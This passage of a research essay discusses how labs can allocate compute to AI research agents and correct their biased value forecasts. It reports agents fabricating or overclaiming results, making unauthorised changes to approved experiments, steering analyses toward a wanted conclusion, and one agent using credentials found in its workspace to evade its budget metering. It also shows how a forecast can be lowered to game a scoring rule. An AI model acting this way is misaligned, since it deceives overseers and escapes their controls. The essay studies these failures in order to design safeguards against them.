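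Large construction projects provide the longest record of this problem. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. On average, rail projects cost 40% more and carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast, which makes the forecast ratio of benefits to costs about twice the real one. Across all project types, benefits were only 6% below forecast, so most of the error came from costs.

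In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) attributes such errors partly to optimism and partly to strategic misrepresentation, or deliberately distorting a forecast to get a project approved. One engineer, asked why cost estimates were always too low, told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg expects optimism to dominate in small projects and misrepresentation in large ones, where more money and prestige are at stake. If agents behave similarly, reviewers should check the largest requests most carefully.

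However, overruns can occur without anyone lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, simulated the choice of 100 projects from 461 Swedish proposals, using forecasts with random errors and no bias. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects still had cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%. At 50%, both rose to about 30%. Selection alone could therefore produce overruns as large as those in most studies. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens and object only to inferring it from the average error of approved projects. To separate the effects of selection and deception, a laboratory also needs results for some proposals its ranking would have rejected.

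#### Do research agents exaggerate?

Language models misreport their preferences when the rules reward it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested several rules for assigning places according to stated preferences. One of these, the Boston mechanism, favours people who rank an option first, which gives participants a reason to misstate their order of preference. The agents manipulated their reports thoroughly under this mechanism and were more truthful under rules where honest reporting was the best strategy.

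There is also plenty of evidence that agents misdescribe finished research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although checks confirmed none of them. The gap between claimed and confirmed successes closed once the system required evidence before accepting a claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 runs in which about half of the reasoning traces analysed contained untested claims.

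Other agents were more careful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Seven of eleven people surveyed had thought the agent would cherry-pick or manipulate its results.

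None of these studies measured whether agents inflate requests for GPUs, and some of the false claims may come from incompetence rather than incentives. Still, a lab that allocates compute based on the value agents claim for their experiments should expect exaggeration and check for it from the start.

### Costs that the estimate leaves out

The Muon proposal included 136 GPU-hours for tuning the two optimisers. If the agent had omitted them, it would have requested 264 GPU-hours instead of 400. At 3 credits per GPU-hour, the apparent net gain would have risen from 360 credits to 768. The laboratory would have discovered the omission only when the agent asked for more time or ran the comparison with badly tuned settings.

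Even the complete request doesn't account for the test's 5% chance of producing no usable result, which lowers its value by 78 credits. It also leaves out the agent's own model calls and the time people spend reviewing the proposal, since neither appears on the cluster's bill. A change that passes the test may also need new code and further checks before the large run can use it, and that work has to be subtracted from the gain.

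If all the proposals share an omission, compute bills that include failed and repeated runs will correct it, but shrinking an estimate towards the average of the other proposals won't. In Hugging Face's data project, for example, an agent that budgeted only for successful runs would have missed whatever GPU time the failed ones used.

Cost estimates also change after approval. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish transport projects from their entry into the national plan. Estimates rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7% after the decision to start building. Officials rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, even when its cost had risen a lot. Eliasson considers this reluctance the root of the problem, because early estimates are bound to be uncertain.

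An agent can avoid the same mistake by repeating the calculation whenever its cost estimate changes, counting only the cost still to come. Suppose the optimiser test turns out to need 700 GPU-hours in total. If the agent has used 60, the remaining 640 will cost 1,920 credits, which is more than the result is worth, so it should stop. If it has used 300, the remaining 400 will cost 1,200 credits, which is less than the result is worth, so it should finish the test.

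### Checking a stated value

#### Reference classes

Reference-class forecasting replaces the proposer's judgment with the record of similar projects. Flyvbjerg developed the method from an idea in a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. For a research agent it has three steps:

1. Collect past experiments of the same kind, including failures.
2. Divide each one's actual cost and value by the figures in its proposal.
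3. Multiply the new proposal's figures by the ratios typical of the class.

Suppose past optimiser tests used 1.3 times their estimated GPU-hours on average, and eight in ten stayed within 1.8 times the estimate. A request for 400 GPU-hours should then count as 520 in the ranking, and the laboratory needs to keep 720 available for an 80% chance of covering the test's actual use.

Multiplying every proposal's stated value by the same ratio makes the budget more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged, as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out. Using a separate ratio for each class of proposal can improve the ranking. If data filters usually deliver 90% of their stated value and new optimisers 40%, a filter with a stated value of 1,000 is worth 900, and an optimiser with a stated value of 1,500 is worth 600.

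Eliasson cites evidence that the method reduced cost overruns in the United Kingdom. But a small share of the Swedish projects accounted for most of the cost growth, so an average ratio would raise the cost estimates too much for most projects and far too little for the worst ones. The choice of reference class can also be manipulated, so someone other than the proposing agent should make it. Ratios from approved experiments already include the effect of the optimizer's curse, so a laboratory that uses them should not also shrink its estimates, because that would correct the same error twice.

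#### A second estimate

Getting estimates from someone who gains nothing from approval addresses the incentive to inflate a project's value. Norway introduced outside checks of early cost estimates for its infrastructure projects, and Eliasson cites a study that found cost overruns fell sharply.

A second estimate also helps the agent choose among ideas, even when everyone is honest. Suppose another forecaster of the same quality makes independent errors. The agent can have this forecaster re-estimate only the winner, or it can average the two forecasters' estimates for all 15 ideas before choosing.

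| Use of the second estimate | Winner's estimate | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.22 |
| To re-estimate the winner | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Averaged with the original before choosing | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Averaged, then shrunk by the new reliability of 0.66 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Re-estimating the winner gives an unbiased estimate without needing a prior, while averaging finds a better idea but brings back part of the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found a similar trade-off in simulated experiments. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on another gave the most accurate average estimate of its value when the options were nearly equal, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they differed greatly. Using all the data without correction was the best way to pick an option in every case. Berman and colleagues also warn that removing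 bias makes an estimate noisier, which can leave a manager unable to tell whether the winner beats the current method.

None of this works unless the errors are independent, and a second copy of the same model will often repeat the first one's mistake. Automated reviewers are also biased. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites audits in which they overrated papers written by language models and marked down statements that flagged risks, so an agent could lose marks for describing its proposal's weaknesses honestly.

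#### Itemised payoffs and a ceiling

The agent should list the probability that Muon helps, the gain if it does, the loss if it doesn't, and the error rates of the test, because a single figure such as "worth 1,560" is hard to dispute. Each of these items can be checked. The owner of the large run can set the gain and loss, and past tests provide the error rates.

Small exaggerations can still produce a large error. Raising the probability that Muon helps from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the value of the test from 1,560 to 2,080. When a value is the product of three items, overstating each by 20% overstates the value by 73%. Checking every item also takes time, so the method suits large requests better than small ones.

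It is quicker to check the estimate against the value of perfect information, which is the most the test could be worth and is 3,000 here. An agent could raise this ceiling by changing its prior, but to no more than 3,750 if the owner of the run has fixed the payoffs. The check catches only large exaggerations, so an agent that inflated 1,560 to 2,900 would pass. These checks make exaggeration harder, but only changing the agent's rewards can remove its incentive to exaggerate.

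### The danger of burying large wins

The shrinking formula assumes that true gains follow a bell curve. Research may instead produce many ideas that do nothing and a few that work very well. Suppose 98% of ideas gain nothing, the other 2% gain 7, and the random errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The reliability is again 0.49, but the formula gives poor estimates.

| Estimate | Value from the shrinking formula | Correct average value |
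|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

An idea with an estimate of 7 is almost certainly one of the rare successes, because a worthless idea would need an error of seven standard deviations to score that high. The formula halves this estimate, so if a full run is worthwhile only for gains above 5, the laboratory would reject its best idea. The formula also overvalues ideas with an estimate of 3.5, which are almost always worthless and scored that high through random error.

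An agent can handle this by using a prior that allows for rare successes, if its records contain enough of them to fit one. Otherwise, it can check unusually high estimates with a pilot run instead of discounting them by formula. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) describes a method that avoids shrinking every experiment's estimate by the same factor. In tests at Meta, the method reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

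An overly strict acceptance rule can also discard real gains. Hu and Tang tried accepting a rewrite only if it passed a standard significance test. On a question-classification task, this lost 7.4 points of real improvement for a small model and 12.3 for a larger one, compared with keeping every rewrite that scored better. Corrected thresholds did not beat that simple rule over whole runs either. A laboratory can therefore correct the gains it reports without making its acceptance rule stricter.

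Shrinking an estimate does not help an idea that the forecaster expects to fail. One idea collected by Bansal and colleagues raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations on a task about predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed. Kimi K3 had predicted a loss of 0.54 and Opus 5.5 a gain of 2.96, so a second forecast from a different model would have kept the idea from being rejected. But the idea was to tell the program whether the data named the person who gave the pizza, which largely reveals whether the request succeeded. Someone should check where the gain comes from before giving cluster time to an idea with an estimate that high.

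## Keeping the agent from favouring its own hypotheses

Shrinking an agent's estimates corrects them when they are too high overall, but it does not help if the agent favours its own hypotheses over rival ones.

Self-preference and confirmation bias can both lead an agent to favour its own hypotheses. Self-preference means rating one's own ideas higher than their quality warrants. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports a belief one already holds, or giving that evidence too much weight. Hiding who wrote a proposal will not remove confirmation bias, because it can affect any belief, including one that someone else suggested.

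### Where favouritism enters

Suppose an agent is convinced that Muon is better than AdamW. It could tilt the research at five points without misreporting a single number.

| Step | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Proposing tests | Repeat a comparison that Muon has already won |
| Tuning | Try ten settings for Muon and two for AdamW |
| Stopping | Stop adding seeds as soon as Muon is ahead |
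| Reading results | Treat a win as proof and a loss as a tuning problem |
| Ranking | Put proposals that build on Muon at the top of the list |

Unequal tuning and early stopping can produce a win for Muon even if the optimisers are equally good. If scores across settings follow a bell curve, the best of ten settings beats the best of two by about one standard deviation on average. If the agent plans four pairs of runs but stops as soon as Muon's average is ahead, it will report a lead for Muon 73% of the time, compared with 50% if it always completes all four pairs.

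### How overconfidence hides a decisive test

A conclusive test removes all uncertainty, so its expected information gain equals the entropy of the prior. An agent that is 95% sure of its own hypothesis therefore expects little from one:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

At 60% confidence, the same test would yield 0.97 bits. Suppose another experiment would take the same amount of cluster time to find out which of two versions of Muon is better, and would yield 0.5 bits. The agent that is 60% sure runs the decisive test first. The agent that is 95% sure compares the two versions without having checked that Muon is worth using.

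The value of information falls even more steeply. With the earlier payoffs, both agents would adopt Muon without a test, so a perfect test helps only by preventing a bad adoption, which would lose 6,000 GPU-hours. The test is therefore worth 2,400 GPU-hours at 60% confidence and 300 at 95%. If it uses 400 GPU-hours, the overconfident agent will skip it. The agent's arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer has to question the prior to find the mistake.

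Overconfidence also makes mistakes last longer. If the agent starts at 60%, one negative result from the 80/20 test lowers the probability to 27%. If it starts at 95%, the probability falls below 50% only after three negative results in a row.

An agent with strong evidence may be right to be 95% sure of a hypothesis. Its record can show whether that level of confidence is usually justified, because about 19 in 20 of the hypotheses it rates at 95% should turn out to be true.

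### Do models prefer their own ideas?

Bansal and colleagues tested whether models favour their own ideas when forecasting machine-learning results. They compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with four other models' forecasts for the same ideas, after adjusting for how optimistic each model was in general. Models rated their own ideas 0.01 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. Even the upper end is less than a tenth of the typical spread in outcomes.

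The results are different for language models that judge text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the answers alone would not explain this gap, because every judge ranked the same text. But physicians had not finished checking the answers, so nobody knows which judges were right.

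Some earlier evidence for self-preference was weaker than it looked. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer only because it cannot tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much more often judges chose their own wrong answers than equally wrong answers from other models. Only about half of the earlier results it re-examined remained statistically significant.

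Telling a judge that it wrote something can also change the score it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored research proposals labelled as either their own or another model's. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, whether or not it was true. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. True authorship made no detectable difference, but the test had little chance of detecting one because it used pairs of proposals that had received nearly equal scores without labels.

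### Do agents favour what they already believe?

The evidence for confirmation bias is stronger, though it varies between models. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed survey data to find out whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some received a paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one, but all had instructions to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

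The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged over the next nine, and differed even more after the final choice. When two agents with opposite beliefs saw almost the same negative estimate, one treated it as a finding and the other as a sign that the method needed adjusting. The same pattern appeared in studies of coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled reports. Most of the analyses were defensible. The bias came from which analyses the agents tried and reported, which a reviewer can't detect from the final report alone.

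Agents also choose one-sided tests when nobody gives them a belief to start with. In a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, the player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and tries to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. If the rule is "any rising sequence", a player who suspects "rising by two" and tries only triples like 8-10-12 will get a yes every time and never find the real rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven language models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Models that did this less tended to find the rule more often. Longer reasoning raised success rates but did not make the tests less one-sided.

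In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it against a set of documents. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, mainly because Luna's searches no longer returned the documents that contradicted it. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in three Claude models. Hypotheses the agents generated themselves had smaller and less consistent effects, so the agents may partly have been deferring to the user.

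An agent may find contrary evidence and still not use it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. In 68% of the reasoning traces, agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and they revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that agents often noticed that they lacked evidence for an answer but gave the answer anyway. In a machine-learning example from *Agon* (2026), a system reported that a model was learning because its loss had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although its success rate was still zero.

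Agents can also abandon hypotheses too quickly. In the two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, then rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. In both studies, they dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours of a six-day project and never fundamentally changed course again. A laboratory that only pushes its agents to refute more will make this problem worse.

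### Why the findings differ

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict a number that an experiment would later check. Their prompts did not reveal who had written an idea, and half of the ideas came from requests for changes that would lower the score, so a model had little reason to favour its own ideas. Ansari and colleagues asked which text was best, so a model's own standards could affect the answer more. A model that believes a claim is likely to write it and later rate it highly, even if it does not recognise the text as its own.

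Confirmation bias may lead an agent to favour whatever hypothesis it is currently working on, even if it didn't propose it. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten steps towards a dead end. Qwen3-Next then changed strategy in only 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after a neutral record of the same length. Whether the earlier work was described as the agent's own or another assistant's made no detectable difference for any model.

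An agent could pass the forecasting test in Bansal and colleagues' study and still favour its own hypothesis when choosing experiments, tuning the rivals, stopping runs or interpreting results. The study's forecasters did none of these tasks.

### Making hypotheses compete

In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended keeping several working hypotheses, because a scientist with only one becomes attached to it. Jhaveri and colleagues tested a simple version of this by making models state two opposing rules at every turn. Average success rose from 42% to 57% for the six models that reasoned before answering, but fell from 19% to 13% for the five that did not. Asking instead for a test that was opposite in some way to the previous one raised success to 55% for the reasoning models and 25% for the others.

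Listing rival hypotheses is useful only if an experiment can tell them apart. In 1964 John Platt described strong inference, a method in which a scientist lists alternative hypotheses, runs an experiment designed to rule some out, and repeats the process with those that remain. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists learn over years of practice to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, but current agents do not do this reliably.

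Suppose Muon has beaten AdamW once, either because Muon is better or because AdamW was badly tuned. Repeating the comparison gives the agent no information about which explanation is right if both make another win equally likely. Retuning AdamW first distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose Muon would beat the retuned AdamW 90% of the time if Muon is better, and 20% of the time if AdamW was badly tuned. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Muon is better, the test gives it 0.39 bits of information about which explanation is right.

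One noisy training run rarely rules out a hypothesis, so an agent should update its probabilities instead of discarding hypotheses outright. A test can be useful even if it doesn't look like an attempt at refutation. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a well-known objection to Wason's study: a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower.

**Equal tuning budgets** help prevent the bias that comes from tuning one method better than another, which strong inference can miss. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that poor tuning of AdamW explained many of the speedups claimed for newer optimisers, so an agent that favours Muon should not be the one tuning AdamW. But giving each method the same number of attempts can also be unfair, because Muon is harder to tune. A better rule is to fix the budget in advance, record how much the last few attempts improved each method,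 and extend the tuning of either one if it is still improving.

**A pooled prior** is a way to deal with overconfidence. The laboratory asks several models separately for the probability that Muon helps and averages their answers. If the answers are 95%, 50% and 35%, the average is 60%, and a perfect test is worth 2,400 GPU-hours instead of the 300 it would be worth at 95%. All the models should be given the same past results. If only the first model was given the project's records, its 95% may be the best estimate, and averaging would lose that information. Pooling also fails if all the models make the same mistake.

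### Hiding the author from the ranker

The results from Chae and colleagues suggest removing any label that identifies a proposal as the ranker's own. The ranker should also work in a new session, because a conversation in which it drafted the proposal shows who wrote it even without a label.

Hiding who wrote each proposal probably won't be enough. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models behind the answers, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. Rewriting every proposal in the same short format should help more, because it removes differences in style and length. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places.

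An anonymous proposal still reflects its author's beliefs. If the proposer and the ranker both learned from the same text that Muon works well on large models, the ranker will find that argument convincing whoever wrote it. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although this figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found favouritism in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen models.

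Adding more copies of the same ranker does not solve this:

remaining error variance = shared part + separate part ÷ number of rankers

If half of the rankers' error variance is shared, averaging ten of them leaves 55% of a single ranker's error variance, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. A ranker from another developer should share fewer mistakes, but developers train on much of the same public text. Only real results can expose an error that every available model makes, which is another reason to run a few low-ranked proposals.

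### Appointing a rival agent

A laboratory can also ask a second agent to design the test most likely to refute the first agent's hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from Xiao and Yu, who told single agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. When the user had made a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 percentage points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened opposing documents more often. A laboratory should therefore test the two-agent arrangement with its own models.

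Criticism alone may change little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents added caveats and carried on. *Agon* describes the opposite failure: an agent accepts cautious criticism without checking it, and the project gradually becomes mediocre.

The rival agent should therefore submit an experiment instead of a review, and state in advance which result would count against the favoured hypothesis. The project should reserve a small share of its GPU-hours for the rival, because the first agent is overconfident in its hypothesis and would undervalue a test that could refute it. An agent told to refute the case for the Muon optimiser may tune Muon badly, so each side should tune the optimiser it is defending, within the same limits.

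### The experiment card

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a written record to stop agents from reinterpreting failed predictions. The agents trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version of the system had drifted into making small refinements to its best design.

In the new system, every experiment has a card with fixed fields. Before training starts, the agents enter the reason for the experiment, the expected result and a falsification clause, which states what result would count against the hypothesis. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment starts. Afterwards, the score, the explanation and the next open question go on the same card.

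Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without a store of one researcher's preferences that helped choose directions. Each version completed 27 experiments. The agents recorded 20 hypotheses as false with the store and 19 without it. One change raised the score by 2.6 points, but the threshold already written on its card was 3, so the agents recorded the hypothesis as false. The best trained controller came from the version without the store. Two failed experiments had led that version's agents to discover that the expert program they were imitating never moved sideways.

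Both versions used the card, so the study does not show how the agents would have behaved without it. The new system also differed from the earlier one in other ways, including a code check before each launch. The high share of failed hypotheses may also result from bold predictions or high thresholds.

A strict threshold can reject real effects. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for ways to forecast simulated financial returns. When one added sentence set a 5% significance level, three commercial agents made fewer false discoveries but also detected fewer real effects. A laboratory should therefore judge whether a prediction held separately from deciding whether to adopt the change. For example, a gain of 2.6 points refutes a prediction of at least 3 but may still be worth having.

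An agent could get around the card by running a quick trial first and then presenting the result as a prediction. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration cannot protect analyses based on language models from p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. The scheduler should log every run, including pilots, and refuse any run without a card. An agent could also change the experiment after approval. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes agents that, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments or an easier comparison, so someone should check the code against the card before launch.

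The card should also record the probability of each hypothesis before and after the test. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that links every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. The hypotheses its agent eventually supported had started with similar probabilities to those it rejected, so the initial guesses did not decide the verdicts. The agent still interpreted the evidence itself, but a laboratory can check the arithmetic. If an agent starts at 60% and the 80/20 test comes out negative, Bayes' rule gives 27%, so an agent that reports 55% has to explain the difference.

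### Bias and deliberate steering

An agent may favour its own hypotheses through bias, without intending to mislead anyone, or it may steer deliberately, choosing or reporting experiments to bring about a conclusion it wants, such as that a safety test is unnecessary. The resulting reports can look the same, but the two kinds of agent would respond differently to safeguards. Telling a biased agent to consider the opposite may help, whereas a steering agent could appear to comply while writing a falsification clause that could never rule out its favoured hypothesis.

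*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) shows how easily agents can steer an analysis toward a hypothesis when told to. One group was told to consider several defensible approaches and choose the result closest to a given hypothesis. Twelve of its 20 plans contained no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of those twelve runs supported the hypothesis. Among agents without that instruction, nine of 20 plans lacked a rule, but only two of those nine runs reported support. A missing rule therefore doesn't prove that an agent intended to steer the analysis. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents would do so without being told to.

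Safeguards against steering have to work without the agent's cooperation. Someone else should set the priors, thresholds and random seeds, and the proposing agent should not be able to edit a card or start an unlogged run. Auditors can later compare the agent's forecasts with results, separately for its own ideas and for rival ones. The comparison is only possible if the rival ideas are tested too, and an agent that controls the queue could prevent that.

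## Training an agent to choose well and report truthfully

The checks in the last two sections limit what an agent can gain by overstating an experiment's value or favouring a hypothesis. Training can also make an agent less likely to do either, because an agent learns to do whatever its reward favours. A laboratory could reward the values an agent states, the gains its experiments deliver, the accuracy of its forecasts, or the improvement in later decisions, but an agent can earn each of these rewards without doing better research.

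| What the laboratory rewards | How an agent can earn it without better research |
|---|---|
| Stated value | State higher values |
| Measured gain | Propose simple changes that are sure to run, or exploit a flaw in the test |
| Forecast accuracy | Choose experiments with obvious results |
| Improvement in later decisions | Argue for a bad default, then run the experiment that reverses it |

Stated value is the worst of these because the reward depends only on the agent's own report. Measured gain is harder to fake, but it doesn't reward useful negative results. A test showing that Muon doesn't help produces no gain, even if it keeps the laboratory from wasting 6,000 GPU-hours.

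The measure closest to what the laboratory wants is how much an experiment reduces regret in later decisions, but measuring this is practical only where the laboratory has the resources to try both options. Someone other than the agent should also record the default decision before the project starts.

### Rewarding the choice and not the work

Most of what a research agent writes is code, commands and notes, and only a small part decides what to do next. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, separated the two in a system from Meta called MIRA. It works in a loop:

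1. A fixed procedure picks the relevant evidence from a permanent record of code, results and notes.
2. One model reads that evidence and either ends the project or writes a work order, which states an objective, an approach and the criteria for success.
3. A fresh coding agent carries out the work order and adds its results to the record.
4. Both models start the next round with an empty memory, so only the record carries over.

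This separation helped even without training. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, it raised GPT-5.5's average score from 67% to 100%, but GPT-5.5 alone achieved most of that gain when it had to write as many tokens as MIRA.

MIRA-AC adds training. The model that writes the work orders also forecasts the remaining return, which is how much further the project's best score will rise. During a project, the agent sees only a proxy score, a measurement that takes little compute and guides its work. Suppose the proxy score starts at 0.40 and the agent runs three experiments.

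| Experiment | Score | Best so far | Immediate gain | Gain from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The second experiment failed, but it may have ruled out an idea and pointed to the third. MIRA-AC can give it credit by comparing what followed with what the model had forecast:

credit for a choice ≈ gain from here to the end − forecast of that gain

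If the model forecast a remaining return of 0.05 before the second experiment, choosing that experiment earns a credit of about 0.10. The credit may be undeserved in any single project, because the third experiment might have worked anyway, but such errors should average out over many projects.

Training then makes choices that received high credit more likely. It uses only the text in which the model reasons about and writes its decision, which made up about a quarter of the output. The coding agent's work receives no credit or blame. The forecasts have a separate training target, the return that followed, so the model gains nothing by choosing experiments that make its forecasts come true.

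#### Results by environment

Samanta and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in four environments. The agent had to find formulas that fit data, discover physical laws, improve small neural networks, or work out which variables in a network cause which. They scored the result of each project on a final test that the agent never saw.

| Environment | Measure on the final test | Untrained | Trained in this environment | One policy trained in the first three |
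|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Solved, out of 100 | 50 | 60 | 63 |
| Physical laws | Quality of the law, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neural networks | Wins over the untrained agent, out of 100 | – | 58 | 55 |
| Causes | Solved, out of 100 | 76 | 48 | 84 |

The single policy did better than the untrained agent in all four environments, including the one where it had been trained to forecast but not to choose experiments. With 100 tasks per environment, none of the gains in tasks solved or comparisons won is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

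The fall from 76 to 48 is too large to be due to chance. Training directly on causal discovery made the agent much worse at it, so a rising proxy score doesn't guarantee better research. Rewarding only success on the final test didn't prevent the decline either. The number of solved formula tasks rose to 65, but the number of solved physics tasks fell from 8 to 6, and causal discovery still fell to 56.

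Training also changed how the agent worked. A language model compared 400 pairs of projects without knowing which agent had run them. The share of projects that included a test to distinguish competing ideas rose from 17% to 28%, and the share that kept trying minor variants of a failing idea fell from 34% to 19%. The methods in the previous section tried to impose these changes from outside. Samanta and colleagues caution that the labels come from a model and don't prove that the new habits caused the better results. The trained agent's readiness to make large changes also hurt its results on some tasks where patient refinement would have worked better.

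MIRA-AC cannot yet be used to judge how much compute a proposal is worth. Its forecast covers the rest of the project and does not compare possible work orders. Samanta and colleagues have not tested it on investigations that take hours or days each, and its reward counts improvements in the score without subtracting the compute used to get them.

### Showing the agent its budget

An agent can weigh cost against gain only if it knows what each experiment costs. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an environment that provides this information. The agent has to improve a smaller language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the program that runs it. The training, testing and data generation services all draw on one budget. Every call reports its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and the services stop when the budget runs out.

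Each of six models had $2,500, with $500 for each of five benchmarks. The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the agent closed, on average.

| Agent | Score | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.48 | $1,910 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.45 | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | $1,096 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.41 | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.33 | $862 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.21 | $162 |

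GPT-6 Sol left 94% of its budget unspent and, on two benchmarks, submitted its system without completing any tests of it. DeepSeek did better than Astra for less money. More money didn't reliably help. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget for two agents on two benchmarks, three of the four results improved, two of them only slightly. In the fourth case, Opus 5 spent about twice as much and scored lower. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

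None of these agents had been trained on the budget or rewarded for saving money or spending it well. A laboratory that wants an agent to learn to spend carefully should reward it for the measured value of each experiment minus the price of the GPU-hours used. If the reward subtracts that price without a fair measure of the experiment's value, the agent will learn to do nothing.

The price also has to cover everything the agent can use. In one run, Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its workspace and checked that requests made with them didn't change its budget. It then sent 15 requests, worth about six cents, before a monitoring agent raised the alarm and Meng and colleagues stopped the run. Training on a reward that counted only metered spending would have reinforced this behavior.

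### Why accuracy scores fail when only the chosen project runs

Rewarding accurate forecasts seems to solve the problem of inflated values, because an agent that exaggerates will be wrong. The usual method is a **proper scoring rule**, under which a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared error:

penalty = (forecast − result)²

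The result is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success is p and the forecast is q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when the agent reports p, so honesty gives the lowest penalty. The second term depends only on how unpredictable the project is, so it is unavoidable for a given project. This is harmless when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with the weather. But a research agent's forecasts determine which project runs, so the agent can reduce the second term by getting the laboratory to choose a predictable one.

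Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two projects. Project A yields 10 with probability 0.5, and project B yields 4 with probability 0.9. The laboratory runs whichever has the higher expected value according to the agent's forecasts, then scores the forecast for that project.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project that runs | Average penalty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.9 | A | 0.25 | 5.0 |
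| 0.3 | 0.9 | B | 0.09 | 3.6 |

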